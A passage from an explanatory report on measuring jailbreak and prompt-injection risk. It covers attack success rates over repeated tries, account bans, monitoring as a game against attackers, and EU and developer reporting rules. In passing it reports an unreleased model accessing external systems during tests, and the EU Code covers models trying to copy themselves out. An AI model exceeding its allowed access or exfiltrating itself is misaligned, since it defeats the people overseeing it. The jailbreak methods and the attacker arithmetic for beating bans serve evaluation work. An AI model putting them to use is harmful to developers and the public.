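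The formula also works in reverse, to estimate how many tries an attacker needs. In the example, an attacker needs about 6,600 tries per goal to reach 95% of the goals. Feng and colleagues tested such estimates on three combinations, with 200 tries per request. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 tries, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

For a fixed total number of tries, testing more goals often gives a more precise estimate than making more tries at each goal. Feng and colleagues simulated a total of 10,000 tries with parameters 0.4 and 4, and got the most precise estimate of $\alpha$ from about ten tries at each of 1,000 goals.

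### When two attacks swap places

An attack that succeeds more often on a single try can succeed less often over many tries. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM is a trained model that adds a misleading string of text to the end of a request, while the other attack scrambles letters and changes capitals at random. ADV-LLM was more successful on a single try, but random scrambling had overtaken it by 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, scrambling had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%.

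The fitted curves explain why the two attacks swap ranks over repeated attempts. They imply success rates on one try of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for scrambling. But ADV-LLM's chance of success on a given request was mostly close to 0 or close to 1, so it soon ran out of new requests on which it could succeed. Scrambling had a small but real chance on more of the requests, so it kept succeeding on new ones as the attempts were repeated.

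A developer who ranks attacks by their success on one try could therefore focus on the wrong attack. A customer who ranks models this way could also choose the wrong model.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

An attacker can benefit from repeating a request even without a jailbreak. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests in plain words to five small open models. They first collected one response to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, and then 10,000 responses to each with the usual randomness.

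| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one response | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B looked equally safe with one response per request. With more responses, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, up to about 1,000 responses per request. Beyond that, Llama gave harmful answers to more requests than Qwen did.

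Some of the increase may come from the added randomness rather than the number of tries, because the single responses were generated without randomness. The results still show that, for most requests, Llama 3.1 8B had a small but nonzero chance of giving a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate such chances from far fewer responses.

Repetition also multiplies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, it will flag at least one of 10,000 harmless responses 63% of the time, and the evaluator will count that request as a success for the attacker. An error rate that would hardly affect a test with one try per goal could account for most of the result here. The low figure for Olmo is somewhat reassuring, because about 82% of its requests went through 10,000 responses without a flag. If false alarms were equally likely on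 every request, the judge wrongly flagged fewer than about one response in 50,000. But its error rate may have been higher on other models' responses. People can check this fairly easily by reading the flagged responses to requests with only one or two flags.

### An 89% rate and a 31% rate

Published attack success rates are often based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that compared two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for the established one.

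The study's method changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The researchers took eight responses with each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge decided whether it was harmful. The established method, GCG, searches for a string of text to add to the request. The researchers ran the search for 500 steps and then took a single response.

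A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. If GCG's string gave every request a 31% chance, six responses per request would have been enough to reach 89%. If instead it always worked on 31% of requests and never on the rest, more responses would not have helped. We can't tell from the published figures which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison would have tested GCG with 392 of the 500 strings its search produced.

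They also ran their own experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 100 harmful requests and 49 responses for each combination of settings. The average success rate on one try stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. But the success rate over 49 tries rose with randomness, even where the average hardly changed. Added randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for others. This is the same effect as in the table of 9.1% averages, but measured on real models.

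Repeating a plain request can work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain requests from another study and sent each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had scored 88% with about 50 tries. The gap between 83% and 88% means little, because the two studies used different judges and some of the 160 requests were not really harmful. But a new jailbreak should at least beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

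All these figures assume that the attacker can recognise a success, which is easy for working computer code but harder for a recipe the attacker can't check. In this experiment, the success rate fell only modestly when a scoring model chose one response for the judge, so an automated scorer seems to solve most of this problem for the requests tested.

### Bans and extra accounts

A company that runs a chatbot can ban people who keep attacking it. Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed try leads to a ban with probability $b$. Let $s$ be the chance that an account succeeds before the company bans it. The account either succeeds at once, or fails, avoids a ban and is back where it started:

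$$s = p + (1-p)(1-b)\,s \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,b}$$

If $p$ is 1% and $b$ is 5%, the probability $s$ that one account succeeds is about 17%. Without bans, it would succeed eventually. But an attacker with $m$ accounts succeeds with probability $1-(1-s)^m$, which is 84% for ten accounts.

| Success per try | Ban after a failed try | One account | Ten accounts | Accounts needed for an even chance |
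|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 84% | 4 |
| 1% | 50% | 2.0% | 18% | 35 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2.0% | 18% | 35 |

When $p$ is much smaller than $b$, the result depends almost entirely on their ratio, so making bans ten times as likely helps about as much as making the model ten times as hard to break. A developer can therefore choose whichever improvement is easier, or make new accounts harder to get.

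Bans harm some innocent people. If a monitor wrongly bans an account after one ordinary request in 10,000, someone who makes 1,000 requests a year has nearly a 10% chance of losing their account within a year.

Bans also don't stop an attacker from practising on a similar open-weight model. If the attacker uses an account only for attacks that worked on that model, the first try on the real target could have a much higher chance of success than 1%.

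### When tries are not independent

The formulas for repeated tries assume that, for a given goal, one try has no effect on the next. The formula for bans also assumes that every failed try carries the same risk of a ban and that accounts are independent of each other. If these assumptions are wrong, the results can be too high or too low.

- **The attacker learns.** An adaptive attacker's chance of success may rise with every try. A forecast from blind repetition will then be too low.
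- **The tries are copies.** If the system always gives the same reply to the same prompt, sending it 100 times is no better than sending it once.
- **The goals differ.** Suppose the 1% in the example is an average, and half the goals have a 2% chance per try while the other half have none. Ten accounts then succeed on 97% of the possible goals but on only 48% of all goals, not 84%.
- **The company links the accounts.** Ten accounts may share a payment card or send nearly identical prompts. If the first ban exposes all ten, the attacker's chance is back to 17%.
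- **The defence changes.** A developer who notices a wave of attacks may add a filter, so the later tries face a different system.

An evaluator can check the first two by plotting the success rate on each successive try among goals the attacker has not yet achieved. If the tries are blind and independent, the curve should stay level or fall, as in the beta example, where it fell from 9.1% to 0.4%. If the curve rises, the attacker is learning, and the evaluator should count whole campaigns instead of single tries.

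### How developers report tries

Developers publish their test results in system cards, and the way they count tries still varies. The tests below are all for prompt injection.

In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every goal had been equally hard, the rate would have reached 99% after 100 attempts. Assuming that the chance of success varied between goals according to a beta distribution that matches the first two figures gives about 85%, which is also far too high. But if 63% of the goals had a 7.5% chance of success per attempt and the rest were impossible, the rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. This suggests that the rate was levelling off by 100 attempts, though three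 figures are too few to be sure.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic broke down attack success rates by number of attempts, type of environment and whether extra safeguards were on. According to VentureBeat, attacks on an agent that used a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With the extra safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. The model would have looked much safer if Anthropic had reported only the coding result or only the rate for one attempt.

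Later Claude models did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers' success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, although by the rule of three up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

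These tests also differ in attacker and environment, which mattered more here than the number of attempts. Opus 4.8's rate of 5.5% was for 15 attempts, but VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker in a coding environment succeeded against the same model on 7.03% of single attempts.

OpenAI has reported averages over attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a score for the newer GPT-6 Sol that implies a failure rate of 2.87%. If this is also an average over single attempts, the success rate after 15 independent tries could be between 2.87% and 35%. Comparing the 2.87% with the 2.0% for Opus 5 therefore doesn't show that the two models are about equally resistant.

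A card can also mention many attempts and still report a success rate per attempt. When Anthropic tested how well Opus 4.5 resisted attacks in a web browser, it gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment but calculated the success rate as a percentage of all attempts. If that rate were 1%, the attacker could have broken anywhere from 1% of the environments, succeeding on every attempt in each, to all of them, succeeding once in each.

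Readers could work out the rates they need if developers published the number of successes for each goal. If $c$ of $n$ independent tries at a goal succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in $k$ tries, for any $k$ up to $n$, is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For a goal with two successes in 100 tries, this gives 19% for ten tries. Averaging over all goals gives the attack success rate for $k$ tries, without any assumption about how the goals differ.

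## Combining the two measures and reporting them

Most AI systems face both accidents and attacks. In the zero-sum version of the two-channel example, watching only channel 2 leads to a loss of 1 unit per accident but 10 per informed attack. The game solution, which puts the reviewer on channel 1 two thirds of the time, leads to a loss of 3.33 per accident or informed attack. Which plan is better depends on the share of incidents that are attacks.

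### The share of attacks at which the best plan changes

Let $q$ be the share of incidents that come from an informed attacker, and $c$ the probability that the reviewer watches channel 1. The other incidents are accidents, 10% of them on channel 1. The expected loss per incident is

$$L(c) = (1-q)(1+3.5c) + q\,\max\{\,10(1-c),\; 5c\,\}$$

As long as $c$ is below two thirds, the attacker uses channel 1, and the formula simplifies to

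$$L(c) = 1 + 9q + (3.5 - 13.5q)\,c$$

If the bracket is positive, any time on channel 1 adds to the loss, so the reviewer should stay on channel 2. If it is negative, more time on channel 1 helps until $c$ reaches two thirds. Beyond that point the attacker switches to channel 2, and watching channel 1 more makes both accidents and attacks more costly. The bracket is zero when

$$q = \frac{3.5}{13.5} = \frac{7}{27} \approx 26\%$$

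| Share of incidents that are attacks | Loss per incident, watching only channel 2 | Loss per incident, game solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| 10% | 1.90 | 3.33 |
| 26% | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 5.50 | 3.33 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 3.33 |

The threshold is well below one half because ignoring attackers who do come adds a loss of 6.67 per attack, while preparing for attackers who never come adds only 2.33 per accident. Dividing 2.33 by the sum of the two gives 26%. A developer can do the same calculation with any two plans, but the threshold will differ. For example, if half of the accidents happened on channel 1, the best plan against accidents would be to watch only channel 1, and the threshold would be one third.

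$q$ is a share of incidents, not of people or requests. In the example of the invented assistant, attackers added 10,000 requests to the million ordinary ones. They sent about 1% of the requests but caused 84% of the failures.

### Why the share is hard to know

Attackers try to look like ordinary users, and informed ones avoid the channel the reviewer is watching, so a reviewer who always watches channel 2 will record no attacks, whatever their true share. The developer learns of the attacks on channel 1 only if somebody traces the damage back to them.

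The share of incidents that are attacks can also change with the defence. Suppose there are 100 accidents a year and 40 people who would attack if the reviewer watched only channel 2. The yearly loss under that plan is 500. Under the game solution, it is 467 if all 40 still attack, but 400 if the solution discourages half of them. Attacks then make up 20 of 120 incidents, or 17%. A developer who compared this figure with the 26% threshold would go back to watching only channel 2. The attackers would return, and the yearly loss would rise to 500.

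To avoid this mistake, the developer should compare yearly totals, using the number of attacks expected under each plan. With $a$ accidents, $m_1$ attacks when the reviewer watches only channel 2, and $m_2$ attacks under the game solution, the game solution is better when

$$a + 10\,m_1 > \tfrac{10}{3}\,(a + m_2)$$

A fall in the number of attacks isn't always due to deterrence. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success is above some minimum. A patient attacker sets a high minimum, and so attacks less often, but each attack is more likely to succeed. If a new safeguard makes attackers wait for a better opportunity, the developer will see fewer but more dangerous attacks.

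Attackers may also move to weaker targets. The game solution accounts for moves between the two channels, but not to a third one that the developer forgot to list. If an attack there causes a loss of 5, an informed attacker will prefer it to the 3.33 available elsewhere, and attacks will seem to stop on the channels that the developer monitors. Attackers can also switch to another company's model. That reduces the first developer's losses but not necessarily the harm to the public, so a regulator should value it less than the developer's shareholders do.

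### Planning without an exact share

The method that Brown and Cox recommend, minimising the greatest expected loss over all plausible attack probabilities, is called robust optimisation. It requires only a range for those probabilities. In the two-channel example, the developer can use the share $r$ of all incidents, accidental or deliberate, that happen on channel 1. The expected loss is

$$10r(1-c) + 5(1-r)\,c$$

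Suppose the developer is confident that $r$ is at least 10%. If $r$ is at most 20%, the reviewer should watch only channel 2, for a loss of at most 2. If $r$ could be as high as 50%, that plan could lose 5, and the game solution is the better choice. The reviewer should switch to the game solution when the top of the range passes one third. The developer no longer has to tell attacks from accidents, but the threshold is the same as before, because a third of all incidents happen on channel 1 when 26% of all incidents are attacks there.

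The method depends on a well-chosen range. If the developer chooses 10% to 20% and every incident is an informed attack, the loss is 10 instead of the maximum of 2 calculated for that range. If the range is too wide, the developer may lose 3.33 per incident when it could have lost only 1.

Brown and Cox also point out that information has no value if it cannot change a decision. A developer who is sure that attacks make up at least 40% of incidents can adopt the game solution without finding out whether the true figure is 50% or 80%.

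Another approach is to model a mixture of attackers. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, give the defender's expected loss per attack as

$$q\,\max_i\,(p_i x_i) + (1-q)\sum_i h_i\,p_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the value of target $i$, $p_i$ is the chance that an attack on it succeeds given what the defender has spent there, and $h_i$ is the probability that a non-strategic attacker picks it. A strategic attacker sees the spending and goes where the expected damage is greatest.

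Shan and Zhuang applied the model to $675 million of US security grants for 47 urban areas. In one case, non-strategic attackers are equally likely to attack New York or Chicago. A government that expects only such attackers protects only those two cities, so a strategic attacker will hit San Francisco. The table shows expected property losses in millions of dollars, calculated from their results.

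| Government's plan | If the attacker is non-strategic | If the attacker is strategic | If both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a non-strategic attacker | 7.5 | 57.0 | 32.3 |
| Assumes a strategic attacker | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Assumes both are equally likely | 16.4 | 24.5 | 20.5 |

The first two plans do equally well when about 27% of attackers are strategic. This threshold is close to the 26% in the two-channel example by coincidence, but it is low for the same reason. When both kinds of attacker are equally likely, wrongly treating all of them as strategic costs only $0.4 million more than the best plan, while treating none of them as strategic costs nearly $12 million more.

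When Shan and Zhuang varied the budget, the game plan was always better if at least 42% of attackers were strategic, though they note that the threshold can exceed one half in extreme cases. Their model needs more information than robust optimisation does, because the government has to know $q$ and every $h_i$. It also assumes that both sides value the targets equally, and it leaves out secrecy and deterrence. A developer who can't supply $q$ and the $h_i$ could reasonably start from the game solution and depart from it only with good evidence that attacks are rare.

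### What to write beside each number

A report should give the loss from accidents and the loss from attacks separately. If 10% of incidents are attacks, watching only channel 2 costs 1.9 per incident on average. A customer who expects half of incidents to be attacks can't work out the relevant loss from that figure, but can from the separate losses of 1 and 10:

$$0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times 10 = 5.5$$

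Each number also needs enough detail to show what it covers. The table gives this detail for a developer who has records of 1,000 accidents, 100 of them on channel 1, and whose reviewer always watches channel 2.

| | Loss from accidents | Loss from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 1.00 per accident | 10.00 per attack |
| Threat | Failures that nobody intended | Someone who wants to do as much harm as possible |
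| Input distribution or attacker model | 10% on channel 1 and 90% on channel 2, as in past records | Knows which channel the reviewer watches |
| Access | Not relevant | Can reach either channel |
| Tries | Each accident counts once | One attack on one channel |
| Effort | 1,000 recorded accidents | Comparison of the only two possible attacks |
| Judge error | None assumed; wrongly recording 2% of channel 2's accidents under channel 1 would raise the result to about 1.2 | None assumed |
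| Kind of figure | Estimate, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 | Exact for this attacker, if the estimated costs are right |

The loss from attacks is exact only because the developer could check every attack. If the developer had instead hired testers who tried only channel 2, the reviewer would have stopped them every time, and they would have measured a loss of zero. Zero is a correct lower bound on the true loss of 10, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it for an estimate.

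### When two attack success rates are comparable

Customers often compare numbers from different developers. Suppose one developer watches only channel 2 and reports a loss of 1 per accident, while another uses the game solution and reports a loss of 3.33 per attack. The first system would lose three times as much as the second in an attack, even though the reported numbers make it look more than three times as safe.

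Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. They give the example of a medical study that compares survival after two years on a new treatment with survival after three years on the old one. Adding patients would not fix the study, because it would still compare survival over different periods.

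To check this condition, a reader needs to know what counts as a success, which goals the testers drew from, what the attacker knew and could do, and how the testers combined several tries into one result. Which details must match depends on the claim. Testers who compare two models should give the attacker the same skill and budget against both, but let it adapt to each model separately, even if the prompts then differ, since attacks that break one model may fail on another.

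The second condition is measurement validity, meaning that each measured rate accurately reflects the quantity it is supposed to estimate. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee this. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. Some attacks add gibberish that may confuse a model into writing nonsense. If the judge mistakes the nonsense for harmful content, those attacks look more successful than they are.

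Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, specifies that the judge should catch the same share of real failures, and wrongly flag the same share of harmless outputs, in both of the conditions being compared. If these shares differ but are known, testers can correct each failure rate before comparing. They should therefore publish the judge's error rates for each model and each type of attack. The chapter also recommends including harmless requests in the test, because a model that refuses to discuss any sensitive subject will otherwise seem very robust.

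An accurate judge doesn't help if failure is poorly defined. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule perfectly, but the result would not measure safety.

Testers can seldom fix a bad comparison afterwards unless they kept detailed records. They should save every response with its goal, its attempt number and the judge's decision, so that others can recalculate the rates on a common basis.

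### What the EU and developers ask for

The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show they comply. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

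Under the Code, companies estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and may express the result as a number or as a word such as "moderate". The Code puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks in the same category as accidents, so a single estimate may cover both. It also lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the possible sources of risk, and a company needs the same information to estimate $q$.

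Safeguards have to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example from jailbreaks. Companies also add a safety margin to allow for weak testing and for someone getting around the safeguards. For ordinary use, they monitor the model after release and test it with the tools they expect it to have.

The Code describes attackers who try to steal the model in the most detail. Security has to withstand at least the equivalent of ten experienced professionals who start with no access to the company and spend several months and up to €1 million. It also has to withstand insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. For misuse, the Code asks testers to match the abilities of the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios, so a company that imagines only unskilled attackers can run a much easier test. A ten-person theft team working for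 three months would put in about 5,000 hours, some fifty times as many as the most persistent outside firm spent on Claude Opus 5's safeguards. Stealing a model is a different task from jailbreaking it, so the comparison is only a rough guide to scale.

Companies report to the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored each test, what access and resources the testers had, and at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each test. The Code's list of contents omits the number of tries per goal and the judge's error rate, though a complete description of a test would include both.

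OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), announced in May, explains how the company's practices align with the Code and with California's law on advanced AI. It sorts risks into tiers, and the assumed attacker changes from one tier to the next. For biological and chemical weapons, the second tier concerns help to novices with a basic technical background, and the third includes help to experts who want to develop new threats. For cyberattacks, the second tier concerns small organisations, and the third, models that can carry out attacks with little or no human help. For loss of control, the attacker may be the model itself.

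OpenAI treats a single round of testing a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people could get it to do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Both practices make sense because testing can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. But OpenAI's capability tiers can't replace a measured worst-case loss, because they describe what a model could help someone do, not how many hours or attempts an attacker would need to get past its safeguards.

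Anthropic's process also starts from attackers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025) describes how the company maps possible actors, their routes of attack and the resulting harm, and then considers how an adversary could misuse the finished system. The report found no public safety framework for at least three of the companies it examined.

These arrangements are still changing. In August 2026, OpenAI admitted that its safety rules were out of date and said it was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal tests. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

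### Common misreadings

Even a carefully written report can lead to false conclusions when someone quotes one number without its conditions. Most of the examples below use figures from the invented assistant and the two-channel game.

| Statement | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|
| "The assistant fails on 0.04% of requests, so attackers will hardly ever succeed." | Attackers don't send average requests. Those who know the weak kind succeed 20% of the time. |
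| "Attacks succeed 20% of the time, so one user in five will get a harmful answer." | Ordinary users rarely send the weak kind of request. |
| "The attack success rate is 10%, so nine attackers in ten will fail." | The rate counts goals, not attackers. An attacker who tries more often or accepts any goal may almost always succeed. |
| "The red team found nothing, so the worst-case loss is zero." | The red team may have missed the best attack. |
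| "A test of 520 prompts had no failures, so the failure rate is 0.57%." | This is an upper limit, and only for inputs like those in the test. |
| "Attacks have halved since the new safeguard, so the system is twice as safe." | The attackers may be waiting, or may have moved somewhere that nobody monitors. |
| "The average loss is 1.9 per incident, so the system is safer than one that loses 3.33." | The ranking reverses if attacks make up more than 26% of incidents. |

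A single successful attack is especially easy to misread. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teams often look for an "existence proof", an example showing that a failure is possible. One example can be enough reason to fix a weakness, but it provides almost no information about how often users run into the failure. To measure that, the developer has to search a random sample of real conversations for the same failure.
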